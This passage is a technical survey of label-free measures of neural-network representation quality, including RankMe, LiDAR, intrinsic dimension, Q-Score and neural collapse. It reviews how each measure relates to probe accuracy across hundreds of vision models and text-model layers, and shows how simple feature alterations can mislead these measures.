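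The estimator that Arputharaj and colleagues use looks at each point's two nearest neighbours. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances to them, and let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. If the points have roughly constant density nearby, the number within a distance $r$ grows as $r^D$, where $D$ is the intrinsic dimension. The closest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within $r_2/m$ of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes, so

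$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-D}.$$

On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first half of the time. In ten dimensions, this happens about once in a thousand times. Ratios close to 1 are therefore a sign of high dimension. The value of $D$ that makes the observed ratios most probable is

$$D = \frac{N}{\sum_i \log \mu_i}.$$

For three points with ratios of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, the logarithms add up to 0.683 and the estimate is 3/0.683, or about 4.4. Real estimates need many more points. Arputharaj and colleagues averaged over random subsamples and batches, and their estimates typically varied by about 8% between batches. The method moderately underestimates dimensions above 20, where even nearby points are too sparse for the density to be constant.

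A low intrinsic dimension is supposed to indicate good features, whereas for RankMe and NE-Sum a high value is supposed to be good. The reasoning is that a network that has learned to ignore irrelevant variation needs fewer numbers to describe what remains.

*Persistence*, a newer measure described in *Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2025), also responds to curved shapes. It joins points that lie within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and adds up how long separate groups, loops and similar structures last. A high total is meant to indicate a rich representation. The paper tests the measure on financial data, user behaviour and recommendations, and leaves images and language for future work.

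### Which shape is best?

These measures differ in what counts as a good feature set. For RankMe, NE-Sum, Self-Cluster and diffusion spectral entropy, it is an even spread, which gives a low Self-Cluster and high values of the other three. For α-ReQ it is a particular rate of decay, and for intrinsic dimension it is a surface that a few numbers can describe. Whitening a network's features would raise RankMe and NE-Sum to their maximum but move $\alpha$ from 1 to 0, so the same change can be an improvement by one measure and damage by another.

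A feature set can have both a high effective rank and a low intrinsic dimension. A curve that winds through 100 dimensions can extend equally in all of them, giving a RankMe of 100 and an intrinsic dimension of 1. Garrido and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained VICReg, another SSL method, with a projector that turned 2,048-number representations into 8,192 numbers. RankMe for the output rose above 2,048 because the projector had bent the surface into additional directions. This could not have added information, so they recommend treating any value above 2,048 as 2,048.

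### LiDAR: separating signal from noise

The projector example is one case of a more general objection. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiDAR* that multiplying features by a suitable matrix can give them almost any spectrum, and that even a random network can have a high effective rank. Some SSL methods also reward high rank directly. VICReg's loss has terms that penalise low variance and correlated outputs, which a network could satisfy with outputs that are useless for any task.

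Changing the spectrum can be useful. The paper that introduced NE-Sum also presents a method that adjusts the decay rate of a trained network's features, and reports that this lets a classifier learn from fewer labels. This can make existing information easier to read out, which is one sense in which a representation can be "good". But a rise in effective rank does not show whether this has happened or whether the extra directions contain only noise.

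LiDAR, short for Linear Discriminant Analysis Rank, uses the self-supervised task to tell the difference. It treats each image as its own class and makes several altered copies of it, in the same way as during training. It then computes two covariance matrices. $\Sigma_b$ describes how the average output differs between images, and $\Sigma_w$ describes how the outputs for copies of the same image differ from their average. LiDAR is the effective rank of

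$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2},$$

using the formula for RankMe with the eigenvalues of this matrix in place of singular values. A small constant added to $\Sigma_w$ prevents division by zero. The result is roughly a count of directions in which images differ from each other by more than their own copies do.

Take the earlier example of two useful directions and one of pure noise:

| Direction | Variance between images | Variance between copies | Ratio |
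|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Useful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Noise | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total variance in each direction is 1, so RankMe for these copies is 3. LiDAR is 2 because it leaves out the noise. Thilak and colleagues prove that adding independent noise coordinates can raise LiDAR by at most a factor that approaches 1 as the small constant approaches zero. LiDAR is also much harder to inflate by stretching. Making one useful direction ten times as long multiplies both its variances by 100 and leaves their ratio at 9, while RankMe drops from 3 to 1.76.

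Thilak and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare how well LiDAR and RankMe ranked networks by linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. They also tested RankMe on altered images, because LiDAR uses them. The comparison included I-JEPA and data2vec, which learn by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image.

| SSL method | RankMe | RankMe on altered images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, settings varied one at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
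| I-JEPA, settings chosen at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

LiDAR did better than ordinary RankMe in every row, but some of the gain comes from using altered images. With random settings for I-JEPA, RankMe on altered images ranked the networks better than LiDAR did. Choosing by LiDAR still gave a more accurate network, at 61.2% against 53.4%, while the best available had 69.0%.

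The I-JEPA runs also show that rank can be misleading during training. RankMe rose early and then fell quickly, and the features were best far from its peak. LiDAR started low and rose steadily, more in line with probe accuracy.

LiDAR treats differences between altered copies of an image as noise, but the alterations may not suit the task. SimCLR's alterations distort colours, so LiDAR discounts a feature that records a flower's colour, even if colour identifies the species. Conversely, if a hospital's mark on an X-ray survives the alterations, LiDAR would count a feature that detects the mark as useful, although it is a shortcut. Thilak and colleagues warn that comparing LiDAR across SSL methods is difficult because the methods use different alterations.

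### Where to compute each measure

Garrido and colleagues proposed computing RankMe on the projector's output, where collapse is most visible, to predict the accuracy of the representation below it. For DINO, whose last projector layer assigns images to clusters, they used the output just before that layer. The prediction works only if the projector's output and the representation improve together, which was nearly always true in their experiments. They also found that effective rank on ImageNet had correlations above 0.99 with effective rank on other datasets.

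Agrawal and colleagues computed $\alpha$ on the network's own features, without a projector. The best place to compute LiDAR depends on the SSL method. For VICReg, LiDAR worked well on the representation but much worse on the projector's output, where it was sometimes negatively correlated with accuracy. The VICReg row in the table also uses the representation for RankMe, so it does not show how RankMe would have performed where it was designed to be used.

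Public collections of networks usually leave out the projector, so engineers who download a network often have to compute these measures on the representation. For this reason, Arputharaj and colleagues computed every measure on the representation. Their RankMe results apply to this common use but do not test RankMe as originally proposed.

Differences in layer width also limit comparisons. RankMe can reach 2,048 for a ResNet-50 representation but only 128 for a projector output of 128 numbers. Tsitsulin and colleagues divide RankMe by the number of dimensions, but Arputharaj and colleagues found that this does not remove the effect of width when the spectrum decays. With $\alpha = 1$, for instance, NE-Sum divided by the number of dimensions is 0.042 for 128 dimensions and 0.004 for 2,048, so the wider layer scores about ten times lower even though its variances decay at the same rate.

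## How label-free measures compare with accuracy across models

Researchers who proposed these measures mostly tested them on narrow sets of networks. Arputharaj and colleagues compared seven of the measures on the same 260 vision models. Intrinsic dimension was the most consistently related to accuracy, with lower dimension going with higher accuracy, but how well each measure worked depended on which networks they compared. They tested neither Q-Score nor prediction depth.

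### The 260 models and two probes

Of the 260 models, 209 learned from labels, 32 from self-supervised training and 19 from both. Most are either convolutional networks from the ResNet (64 models), RegNet (63) and ConvNeXt (52) families or vision transformers (55). The six main datasets cover everyday objects (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), flowers (Flowers-102), dishes (Food-101), scenes (Places-365) and satellite images of land use (EuroSAT). The ImageNet results deserve less weight because most of the models had trained on ImageNet.

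Arputharaj and colleagues froze each model and measured accuracy with two probes. One is a linear probe fitted by least squares. If $X$ holds the features and $Y$ has a column for each class, with 1 for images of that class and 0 for the rest, the weights are

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y, \qquad \lambda = 0.001.$$

This takes one calculation instead of a training run. The other is a k-NN probe with k = 1 (1-NN), based on cosine similarity.

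Arputharaj and colleagues then computed the Spearman correlation between each measure and accuracy. Many of the models are closely related, and the DINOv2 base model appears twice, from two repositories. Treating them as independent would make the results look more certain than they are, so the team grouped models with the same base architecture, number of features and type of training. They drew whole groups at random 1,000 times to see how much each correlation varied. They also corrected for the number of correlations tested, since some would look significant by chance.

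### Results for all models together

Each cell gives the correlation with least-squares accuracy, then with 1-NN accuracy. Brackets mark correlations that were not statistically significant.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | RankMe | NE-Sum | Self-Cluster | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 / −0.55 | 0.24 / 0.34 | 0.23 / 0.50 | (−0.18) / −0.53 | 0.33 / (0.04) |
| ImageNet | −0.63 / −0.67 | 0.22 / 0.37 | (0.10) / 0.40 | (−0.09) / −0.44 | (0.16) / (−0.03) |
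| Food-101 | −0.37 / −0.37 | 0.38 / 0.47 | 0.41 / 0.58 | −0.30 / −0.58 | 0.27 / (0.02) |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 / −0.69 | (0.09) / 0.31 | 0.41 / 0.60 | −0.26 / −0.55 | (0.15) / 0.19 |
| Places-365 | −0.18 / −0.21 | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.30 / 0.54 | −0.27 / −0.60 | 0.37 / (0.04) |
| EuroSAT | −0.21 / −0.25 | 0.42 / 0.56 | −0.26 / (0.03) | (0.09) / −0.36 | 0.55 / 0.33 |

Intrinsic dimension is the only measure with a significant correlation in every cell, always in the expected direction. On scenes and satellite images, however, RankMe's correlation is about twice as large.

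If intrinsic dimension and accuracy followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of −0.60 would mean that the model with the lower intrinsic dimension was more accurate in about 71% of pairs of models. At −0.18, the share would be about 56%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

α-ReQ did badly. If a decay rate of 1 were ideal, accuracy should rise as $\alpha$ approaches 1 from below. Among models with $\alpha$ below 1, it fell instead, with correlations of −0.54 on CIFAR-100, −0.35 on ImageNet and −0.32 on Places-365. The choice of fitting range can even reverse the result. On Flowers-102, the correlation between $\alpha$ and accuracy was 0.31 with a fit to most of the spectrum and −0.29 with a fit that stopped halfway.

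The choice of probe can also change the correlation with accuracy. On DTD, a texture dataset and one of the four additional datasets, RankMe's correlation was −0.40 with least squares and 0.53 with 1-NN. The reversal was largest for ResNets, at −0.69 and 0.68. This may be because DTD has only 1,880 training images, while many of the ResNets have 2,048 features. Least squares is especially prone to fitting noise when these two numbers are close, so it may have lowered the accuracy of the wider ResNets, which can also have a higher RankMe.

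### How pooling hides a relation

A correlation across all models mixes differences within architecture families with differences between them. Suppose family A has narrow layers and family B has wide ones, so that every B model has a higher RankMe than every A model. The table gives two hypothetical sets of accuracies.

| Model | RankMe | Accuracy, case 1 | Accuracy, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 200 | 80% | 80% |
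| A2 | 250 | 82% | 82% |
| A3 | 300 | 84% | 84% |
| B1 | 1,000 | 79% | 70% |
| B2 | 1,200 | 81% | 72% |
| B3 | 1,400 | 83% | 74% |

Within each family, a higher RankMe always goes with higher accuracy, so the Spearman correlation is 1. Across all six models, the correlation is only 0.20 in case 1, where the families are about equally accurate. In case 2, where family B is less accurate, the correlation is −0.54, and the model with the highest RankMe is ten points less accurate than the best model.

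The real models behaved somewhat like case 1. On Flowers-102, RankMe's correlation with least-squares accuracy was 0.09 across all models but between 0.36 and 0.70 within the four families. On Places-365, it was 0.46 overall and between 0.65 and 0.94 within families. Across six datasets and four families, 23 of RankMe's 24 within-family correlations were significant, the exception being vision transformers on ImageNet. Arputharaj and colleagues advise against using these measures to rank models from different families together.

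Intrinsic dimension did worse within families, correlating significantly with accuracy in 16 of the 24 cases. For ResNets, the correlation was not significant on four of the six datasets. RankMe may therefore be the better choice for comparing models of the same family.

But a family's models also differ in width, the number of features in the representation. The RegNets in the study range from fewer than 400 features to 4,920. The wider ones tend to be larger networks, and RankMe can never exceed the width, so a high RankMe may only reflect a larger model rather than better use of its features. Arputharaj and colleagues also split the models into four bands by width, so we can check this. The table counts the significant correlations in the expected direction, out of 24 for each grouping.

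| Measure | Within architecture families | Within width bands |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 23 | 3 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 16 | 16 |
| NE-Sum | 15 | 4 |
| Self-Cluster | 10 | 5 |

RankMe's advantage nearly disappears when models have similar widths. Its three remaining successes are all in the widest band, which starts at 1,792 features and still includes models with more than twice as many. Much of RankMe's success within families seems to come from width, which an engineer can look up without computing anything. The width bands mix architectures, so pooling could also hide a relation there, but intrinsic dimension does just as well in the same bands as it did before. This result is better evidence for intrinsic dimension than the pooled correlations.

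### Self-supervised and supervised models

How well a label-free measure tracks accuracy depends as much on how the models were trained as on their architecture. For self-supervised models, Self-Cluster correlated strongly with least-squares accuracy on five of the six datasets, with correlations from −0.63 to −0.91. The paper's discussion reports strong correlations on all six, but in its table the correlation on EuroSAT is −0.25 and not significant. For supervised models, the six correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.09, and none was significant.

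Arputharaj and colleagues attribute this to the training objectives. Many self-supervised methods push representations apart, so if the representations don't spread out, it is a sign that training went badly. Supervised training isn't designed to spread them out. Self-Cluster was close to 1 in many of the supervised vision transformers, which means nearly all the representations pointed in the same direction or its opposite.

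A linear probe can work well on such features. For example, if every cat has the representation (10, 1) and every dog (10, −1), the cosine between a cat and a dog is 0.98, but the second coordinate separates them perfectly. In real features, noise in other coordinates could easily be larger than this difference, which would hurt 1-NN more than a linear probe. Self-Cluster's correlations with 1-NN accuracy were indeed significant for supervised models on all six datasets, from −0.40 to −0.52. The 1-NN probe compares images by cosine and Self-Cluster summarizes the same cosines, so some agreement between them is built in.

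NE-Sum also worked better for self-supervised models. It correlated significantly with accuracy on all six datasets for these models but on only three for supervised models, and one of those three correlations was in the wrong direction. Intrinsic dimension correlated significantly with accuracy on five datasets for self-supervised models and three for supervised models. The self-supervised results come from only 32 models, three of which had later been fine-tuned on ImageNet, according to the paper's model list.

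### The condition number and the least-squares solver

The condition number is the largest singular value of the feature matrix divided by the smallest nonzero one. With least squares, it had significant positive correlations with accuracy on four datasets, including the highest of any measure on EuroSAT.

The least-squares formula shows why this is suspicious. Along a direction with singular value $\sigma$, the fitted weight is the matching component of the labels times $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, this factor is 0.1 for a singular value of 10 and about 9.1 for a singular value of 0.1. The same amount of label noise therefore changes the weight on the second direction about 90 times as much as the weight on the first. The condition number affects how this probe behaves even if the features contain the same information.

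With the 1-NN probe, which solves no such equation, the correlations fell almost to zero on CIFAR-100, Food-101 and Places-365, although a correlation of 0.33 remained on EuroSAT. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore attributed the correlations mainly to the solver and dropped the measure from the rest of their analysis.

Dropping the condition number was reasonable, but the explanation seems incomplete. If a high condition number makes the fit less stable, models with high values should be less accurate, but the observed correlations with accuracy are positive. The condition number also appears to have kept a correlation of about 0.35 on CIFAR-100 in a smaller test with linear probes trained by gradient descent, so the effect is not specific to one solver.

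Width may partly explain the correlation here too. A wider layer tends to have more very weak directions, which raises the condition number, and gives a linear probe more features to use. Among models with more than 520 features, the correlation on CIFAR-100 was only 0.04 to 0.15 within each width band.

### Model size and other studies

Larger networks might have both lower intrinsic dimension and higher accuracy, in which case intrinsic dimension would not help predict accuracy once the parameter count is known. Arputharaj and colleagues tested this with *partial correlations*, which measure how strongly two quantities correlate after removing the part of each that model size can predict.

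| Dataset | Correlation | After controlling for parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.63 | −0.67 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | −0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | −0.43 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | −0.21 |
| Places-365 | −0.18 | −0.02 |

The relation also remained significant on EuroSAT. Size explains the weak relation on Places-365 and some of the relation on Food-101 and CIFAR-100, but little of it on ImageNet or Flowers-102.

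Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, provide a separate check on 33 self-supervised models, using a different estimator of intrinsic dimension. They argue that the nearest-neighbour estimator used in the 260-model study can fail even on simple shapes. If points are evenly spaced along a coil, each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. As the ratio of those two distances approaches 1, the estimated dimension grows without limit, although the coil has only one dimension.

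Mordacq and colleagues' estimator, IDEST, estimates the dimension $d$ of the surface on which a set of points lies. It uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points. For $n$ points, the tree's total length grows roughly as $n^{(d-1)/d}$. On a line, adding points between existing ones does not make the tree longer. In a plane, four times as many points make it about twice as long. IDEST measures the length for samples of increasing size and calculates $d$ from the rate of growth.

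Models with lower dimension again had higher linear-probe accuracy, with Spearman correlations of about −0.8 on ImageNet, two collections of wildlife photographs and the scene dataset SUN397. Kendall's tau was about −0.6, so the model with the lower dimension was more accurate in about 80% of pairs. Dimension computed only on ImageNet images also helped predict accuracy on other datasets. The strong correlation on SUN397 suggests that the weak one on Places-365 does not extend to scene recognition in general, though the two results come from different models and estimators.

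Mordacq and colleagues cite a theorem that may explain the pattern. It bounds the error of a classifier that fits its $N$ training examples perfectly, and the bound scales as $N^{-1/d}$. With 10,000 examples, this factor is 0.40 for $d = 10$ and 0.63 for $d = 20$. But the bound is only an upper limit, and it also depends on other constants.

A high count of straight directions can also go with good accuracy. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) measured another such count, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, in 52 ImageNet classifiers, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$. Its Pearson correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.50, or 0.67 after controlling for parameter count. This is consistent with the results for intrinsic dimension, since features can have a high effective rank and a low intrinsic dimension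 at once. However, the analysis does not control for width, which limits this measure just as it limits RankMe.

Yadav also claims to show that the geometry causes the accuracy, because adding noise to networks changed their geometry and lowered their accuracy. But noise also destroys information about the images, which would lower accuracy regardless of the geometry. In another test, Yadav improved the geometry by keeping only the directions that account for 95% of the variance. Accuracy stayed almost exactly the same, though we would expect it to rise if better geometry caused better accuracy.

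Representations can be useful for more than classification. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) tested *compositional binding*, the ability to represent which elements of an image go together. A representation that lacks it might record that an image contains red, blue, a square and a circle, but not which shape is red. Standard geometric measures had almost no correlation with this ability, but a measure of how the output responds to small changes in the input tracked it reliably.

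### Choosing a layer in a text model

Geometry can also help choose among the layers of a single model. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, probed the layers of 25 text models on 13 datasets and found that the last layer was often not the best. The best layer depended on the task and on how they reduced a text's token vectors to one. It was in the first third of the model in 61% of cases when they averaged the vectors, and in the last third in 67% of cases when they used the vector of a special token that represents the whole text.

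Finding the best layer normally takes labels and a probe for each layer. Batra and colleagues instead propose the *Stable Geometry Index*, which scores layer $\ell$ without labels:

$$G_\ell = R_\ell + C_\ell + S_\ell + P_\ell.$$

- $R$ (residual) is high if a power law describes the layer's spectrum poorly.
- $C$ (capacity) is high if the effective rank is high. It equals $Z(1+Z)$, where $Z$ is the effective rank on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 for the model's lowest layer value to 1 for its highest.
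- $S$ (stability) is high if the condition number is low and the intrinsic dimension is high.
- $P$ (depth) depends only on the layer's relative position $d$. It rescales $d^4(1-d)$, which peaks four-fifths of the way through the model.

The main test used 12 *encoders*, models such as BERT that read a whole text at once. Batra and colleagues combined them with different datasets, probes and ways of forming one vector, which gave 383 cases. Choosing the layer with the highest index improved the probe's score by an average of 1.20 percentage points over the last layer. Always choosing the best layer would have gained 3.00 points, so using the index gave 40% of the possible gain. The chosen layer was among the three best in 52% of cases, compared with 39% for the last layer. The 95% interval for the average gain is 0.85 to 1.54 points, but many of the 383 cases share a model or a dataset, so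 the uncertainty is probably larger.

Some of the gain comes from the layer's position rather than its geometry. The depth term gives its full point to layer 10 of a 12-layer model and nothing to the last layer. Without this term, the average gain was 0.73 points. Effective rank is the most important term, since removing it reduced the gain to zero. Used alone, however, it gained only 0.45 points. Choosing the layer by intrinsic dimension alone was 0.90 points worse than using the last layer.

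Results for all types of model show where the method fails:

| Task | Gain over last layer (points) | Remaining gap to best layer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying single texts | 3.18 | 1.97 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 1.69 | 9.41 |
| Classifying pairs of texts | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.06 | 1.10 |

The gain was also only 0.11 points for *decoder-only* models, the type used in most chatbots. In the main study these models answered only multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether the small gain is due to the task or the type of model. In a smaller test with a four-billion-parameter decoder, also on multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.89 points.

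For rating sentence similarity, the encoders' best layer had a lower index, on average, than their last layer. The index can also work for a model on one task and fail on another. For DistilBERT, a small six-layer encoder, the index's correlation with probe scores across layers was 0.94 when classifying single texts and −0.89 when classifying pairs. The vector was formed differently in each case.

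Batra and colleagues treat high intrinsic dimension as better, while in the vision studies lower was better. Both can be true, because Batra and colleagues compare layers within a model and the vision studies compare the last layers of different models.

The index scores each layer relative to the model's other layers, so it also cannot show whether the model has become better or worse. If further training lowered the effective rank of every layer by the same amount, the capacity term would not change.

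### Comparing models and tracking one network

The vision studies compare finished models that differ in architecture, size, training data and training method. To find out whether further training has damaged a network, an engineer has to compare two versions of the same network. A correlation across models is not enough to judge this, because it may not hold between versions of one network, just as a pooled correlation may not hold within a family of models.

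Intrinsic dimension can correlate negatively with accuracy across networks even when the two fall together within each network. Suppose three networks have intrinsic dimensions of 30, 25 and 20 and accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, which gives a correlation of −1. If further training lowers each network's intrinsic dimension by 2 and its accuracy by 5 points, the correlation across the three is still −1. An engineer who relied on that correlation would wrongly read the drop in intrinsic dimension as a sign that each network had improved.

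Yadav trained 11 networks and found that the number of directions in use early in training predicted which would be most accurate at the end. This could help decide which runs to continue, but because the comparison is still between models, it does not show that a rise within one run means its features have improved.

Evidence from single training runs suggests that these measures don't move steadily with quality. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed RankMe and the rate of spectral decay through the training of two families of language models. The representations first collapsed rapidly, then expanded into many more directions as memorisation of short word sequences peaked. The representations expanded again when the models were trained further to follow instructions or match people's preferences.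 Performance improved on data like those used for this further training, but robustness on other data got worse.

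## What each measure registers when features are altered

When RankMe falls during training, the features may have lost information, or they may hold the same information in another form. We can test how each measure responds to each case by altering the features in ways whose effect on the information is known. If a measure changes under an alteration that provably loses no information, the measure depends on something other than the information.

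### Rotating the final features

Let $h$ be an image's final representation and $W$ the weights of the head. Replace $h$ with $Rh$, where $R$ is a rotation, and replace $W$ with $WR^\top$. Because $R^\top R = I$,

$$(WR^\top)(Rh) = Wh,$$

so the network gives exactly the same outputs as before. A rotation also preserves all distances and angles between representations, as well as the singular values of the feature matrix. It follows that k-NN accuracy, prediction depth, RankMe and intrinsic dimension do not change. A linear probe also loses nothing, even with the usual penalty on the sum of its squared weights, because rotating the weights leaves that sum the same.

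Rotating the features can change Q-Score completely. For example, a vector with 100 coordinates, one equal to 1 and the rest 0, has a score of 0.99 if the active coordinate belongs to the discriminative set. A rotation can turn this vector into one of the same length where every entry is 0.1. No entry then exceeds the mean, so no feature is highly active and the score is undefined.

A single rotation can do this to all 100 vectors of this kind. It sends one to the vector of 0.1s and each of the others to a vector with fifty entries of 0.1 and fifty of −0.1. These mixed-sign vectors have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so the threshold is 0.4 and again no entry passes. Every image that had a score of 0.99 now has none, but the network classifies every image as before.

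Ordinary training would not produce this rotation in a ResNet, whose final features cannot be negative, but a smaller rotation could occur. If a network spreads a stripe detector evenly over two coordinates, one of them previously unused, no entry becomes negative and the score for a zebra falls from 0.99 to 0.69. Two training runs could differ in this way and recognise zebras equally well.

### Rescaling features

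If we replace $h$ with $Ah$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, and the head's weights $W$ with $WA^{-1}$, the outputs are again identical. A linear probe with no penalty on its weights can also do just as well as before, since it can still represent all the same classifiers. But distances and singular values can change.

For example, suppose the first of two coordinates is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second records lighting. The training images are a cat at (1, 0) and a dog at (−1, 3), and the test image is a cat at (1, 3). The test image is 3 units from the cat and 2 from the dog, so a nearest-neighbour probe classifies it as a dog. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10, the distances become 3 and 20, and the probe classifies it as a cat. A linear probe that uses only the first coordinate is correct in both cases.

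RankMe can fall as k-NN accuracy improves. If a representation has two directions with equal singular values, multiplying one by 10 lowers RankMe from 2 to 1.36. Q-Score can rise even when the representation has not improved. An image with two equally active discriminative features out of 100 has a score of 0.69, and making one of them ten times as large raises the score to 0.98.

An ordinary network allows this kind of rescaling. Multiplying by 10 before or after replacing negative values with zero gives the same result, so we can make a unit's incoming weights ten times as large and its outgoing weights a tenth as large without changing the network's output.

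Rescaling the final features can also change prediction depth. Suppose a network has probes 0 to 5, with probe 4 at the final features and probe 5 at the softmax, and an image's answer settles at probe 3. If the rescaling changes the vote at probe 4, the image's depth rises from 3 to 5, even though the network's answer and all earlier features are unchanged.

An invertible map cannot change the true dimension of the surface on which the features lie, but it can change the estimated dimension. For example, if 10,000 points are scattered over a square and one side is squashed to a millionth of its length, the points lie almost on a line, and an estimate from nearest neighbours will be close to 1 instead of 2.

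The guarantee for linear probes fails if the probe penalises large weights. With the penalty of 0.001 used by Arputharaj and colleagues, a least-squares probe keeps a share $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+0.001)$ of the signal it would fit without the penalty along a direction with singular value $\sigma$. If rescaling shrinks $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.01, this share drops from 99.9% to 9%.

### Adding noise

Suppose the features have ten uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, one of which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Adding 90 coordinates of random noise, also with variance 1, raises RankMe from 10 to 100, even though the noise contains no information about the images.

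Adding noise coordinates to the features does not raise the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach with two classes. For any given noise values, the extra coordinates only shift the classifier's threshold, and a threshold that varies with the noise cannot be right more often than the best fixed one. But a probe trained on few labels may do worse, because it can fit the noise.

The noise harms the k-NN probe more. A difference in class adds 4 to the squared distance between two images, but the noise's total contribution varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 27, so an image's nearest neighbours depend mostly on chance. If this noise is present at the final features, late probes may predict a different class from the network, which raises prediction depth. Q-Score may fall because the noise accounts for part of each vector's length.

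Noise also raises the true intrinsic dimension by 90. That increase would wrongly suggest that the features got worse, while the increase in RankMe would wrongly suggest that they improved. However, adding a single noise direction with a singular value 100 times as large as each of the other ten lowers RankMe from 10 to 1.7.

### Deleting what the test set does not need

Some alterations remove information without changing any of the measures. For example, a network may have a feature that is active only for zebras. If the images used to train and test the probes include no zebras, setting that feature to zero does not change the images' representations, so every measure computed from them stays the same, including the label-free ones.

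The loss can also go unnoticed when the test set includes the affected images but their labels are too coarse. If the features no longer distinguish between two breeds of dog and both are labelled "dog", accuracy may not fall. RankMe might fall, but it would not show whether the lost direction had encoded breed or lighting.

### Inserting layers that copy their input

A layer can pass on its input unchanged. In a residual network, where each layer adds an update to its input, this happens when the update is zero. Adding such layers changes neither the network's function nor its final features, so only prediction depth can change.

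Two networks that compute the same function can give the same image different prediction depths. Suppose an image has a depth of 3 in a network whose last probe is number 5. If we insert four copying layers, each with its own probe, just after the input, the depth becomes 7 out of 9. If we insert them just after the answer has settled, the depth stays at 3, but out of 9. As a share of the network, the depth goes from 0.60 to 0.78 in the first case and to 0.33 in the second.

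Further training normally leaves the number of layers unchanged, but it could still lower a network's prediction depths without changing its outputs or final features. For example, the network could learn to separate cats from dogs two layers earlier and then do nothing in the next two layers.

### Neural collapse

These artificial alterations have a counterpart in ordinary training. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported that when training continues after a classifier has fitted all its training images, the final features of each class contract towards a single point. They called this *neural collapse*. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list four properties:

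1. Images of the same class have nearly the same representation.
2. The class averages are equally far from their common centre and as far apart as possible. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle.
3. The head's weights for each class point in the direction of that class's average.
4. The network in effect chooses the class with the nearest average.

The usual measure of the first property is

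$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class averages and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which works even when the averages do not span every direction. A value near zero means that the spread within classes is tiny compared with the spread between them. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that later studies found a weaker form in intermediate layers, where it could make k-NN probes agree earlier and so lower prediction depth.

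Under complete collapse with $K$ equally common classes, the centred features have exactly $K-1$ nonzero singular values, all equal, so RankMe is $K-1$ however wide the layer is. A ten-class network with 512 features would have a RankMe of 9 and could still classify all of these images correctly.

Partial collapse can lower RankMe almost as much as complete collapse, without losing any information. Suppose nine between-class directions each have a singular value of 1 and 500 within-class directions each have a singular value of 0.1. RankMe is then about 415. If the within-class directions shrink by a factor of 100, RankMe falls to about 14. This rescaling is invertible, so an unpenalised linear probe could still recover everything it could before.

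The intrinsic dimension estimate does not change if each image's two nearest neighbours belong to its own class before and after the shrinking, because both distances shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. At complete collapse, the distances are zero and the estimate is undefined. Q-Score could be high or undefined, because the four properties do not depend on how the class averages line up with the coordinates.

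### Training images, test images and accuracy

A measure of shape can also move in opposite directions on training and test images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) measured collapse on both sets of images for several kinds of network trained on five image datasets. Features usually collapsed on the training images but never came close on the test images. When the number of CIFAR-10 training images was increased from 12,500 to 50,000, features within each class became more spread out for training images and less spread out for test images.

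Collapse is also not necessary for good test accuracy. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, altered the training objective to encourage collapse in some networks and prevent it in others, and both groups were about equally accurate on new data. They also trained small transformers on arithmetic problems, where networks memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. The features began to cluster by class while the networks were still only memorising. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because they change the degree of collapse directly.

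### What collapsed features still contain

Hui and colleagues argue that complete collapse would destroy the information needed to distinguish classes within a group. Their example is a network trained to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. If every test image collapses to one of two points, a classifier given only those points can predict at most two of the ten classes. When the classes are equally common, its accuracy is at most 20%, even if the network sorts animals from objects perfectly.

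Collapse is less complete in practice. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. By the standard measures, the features collapsed into five clusters, but after 1,000 epochs each cluster still contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

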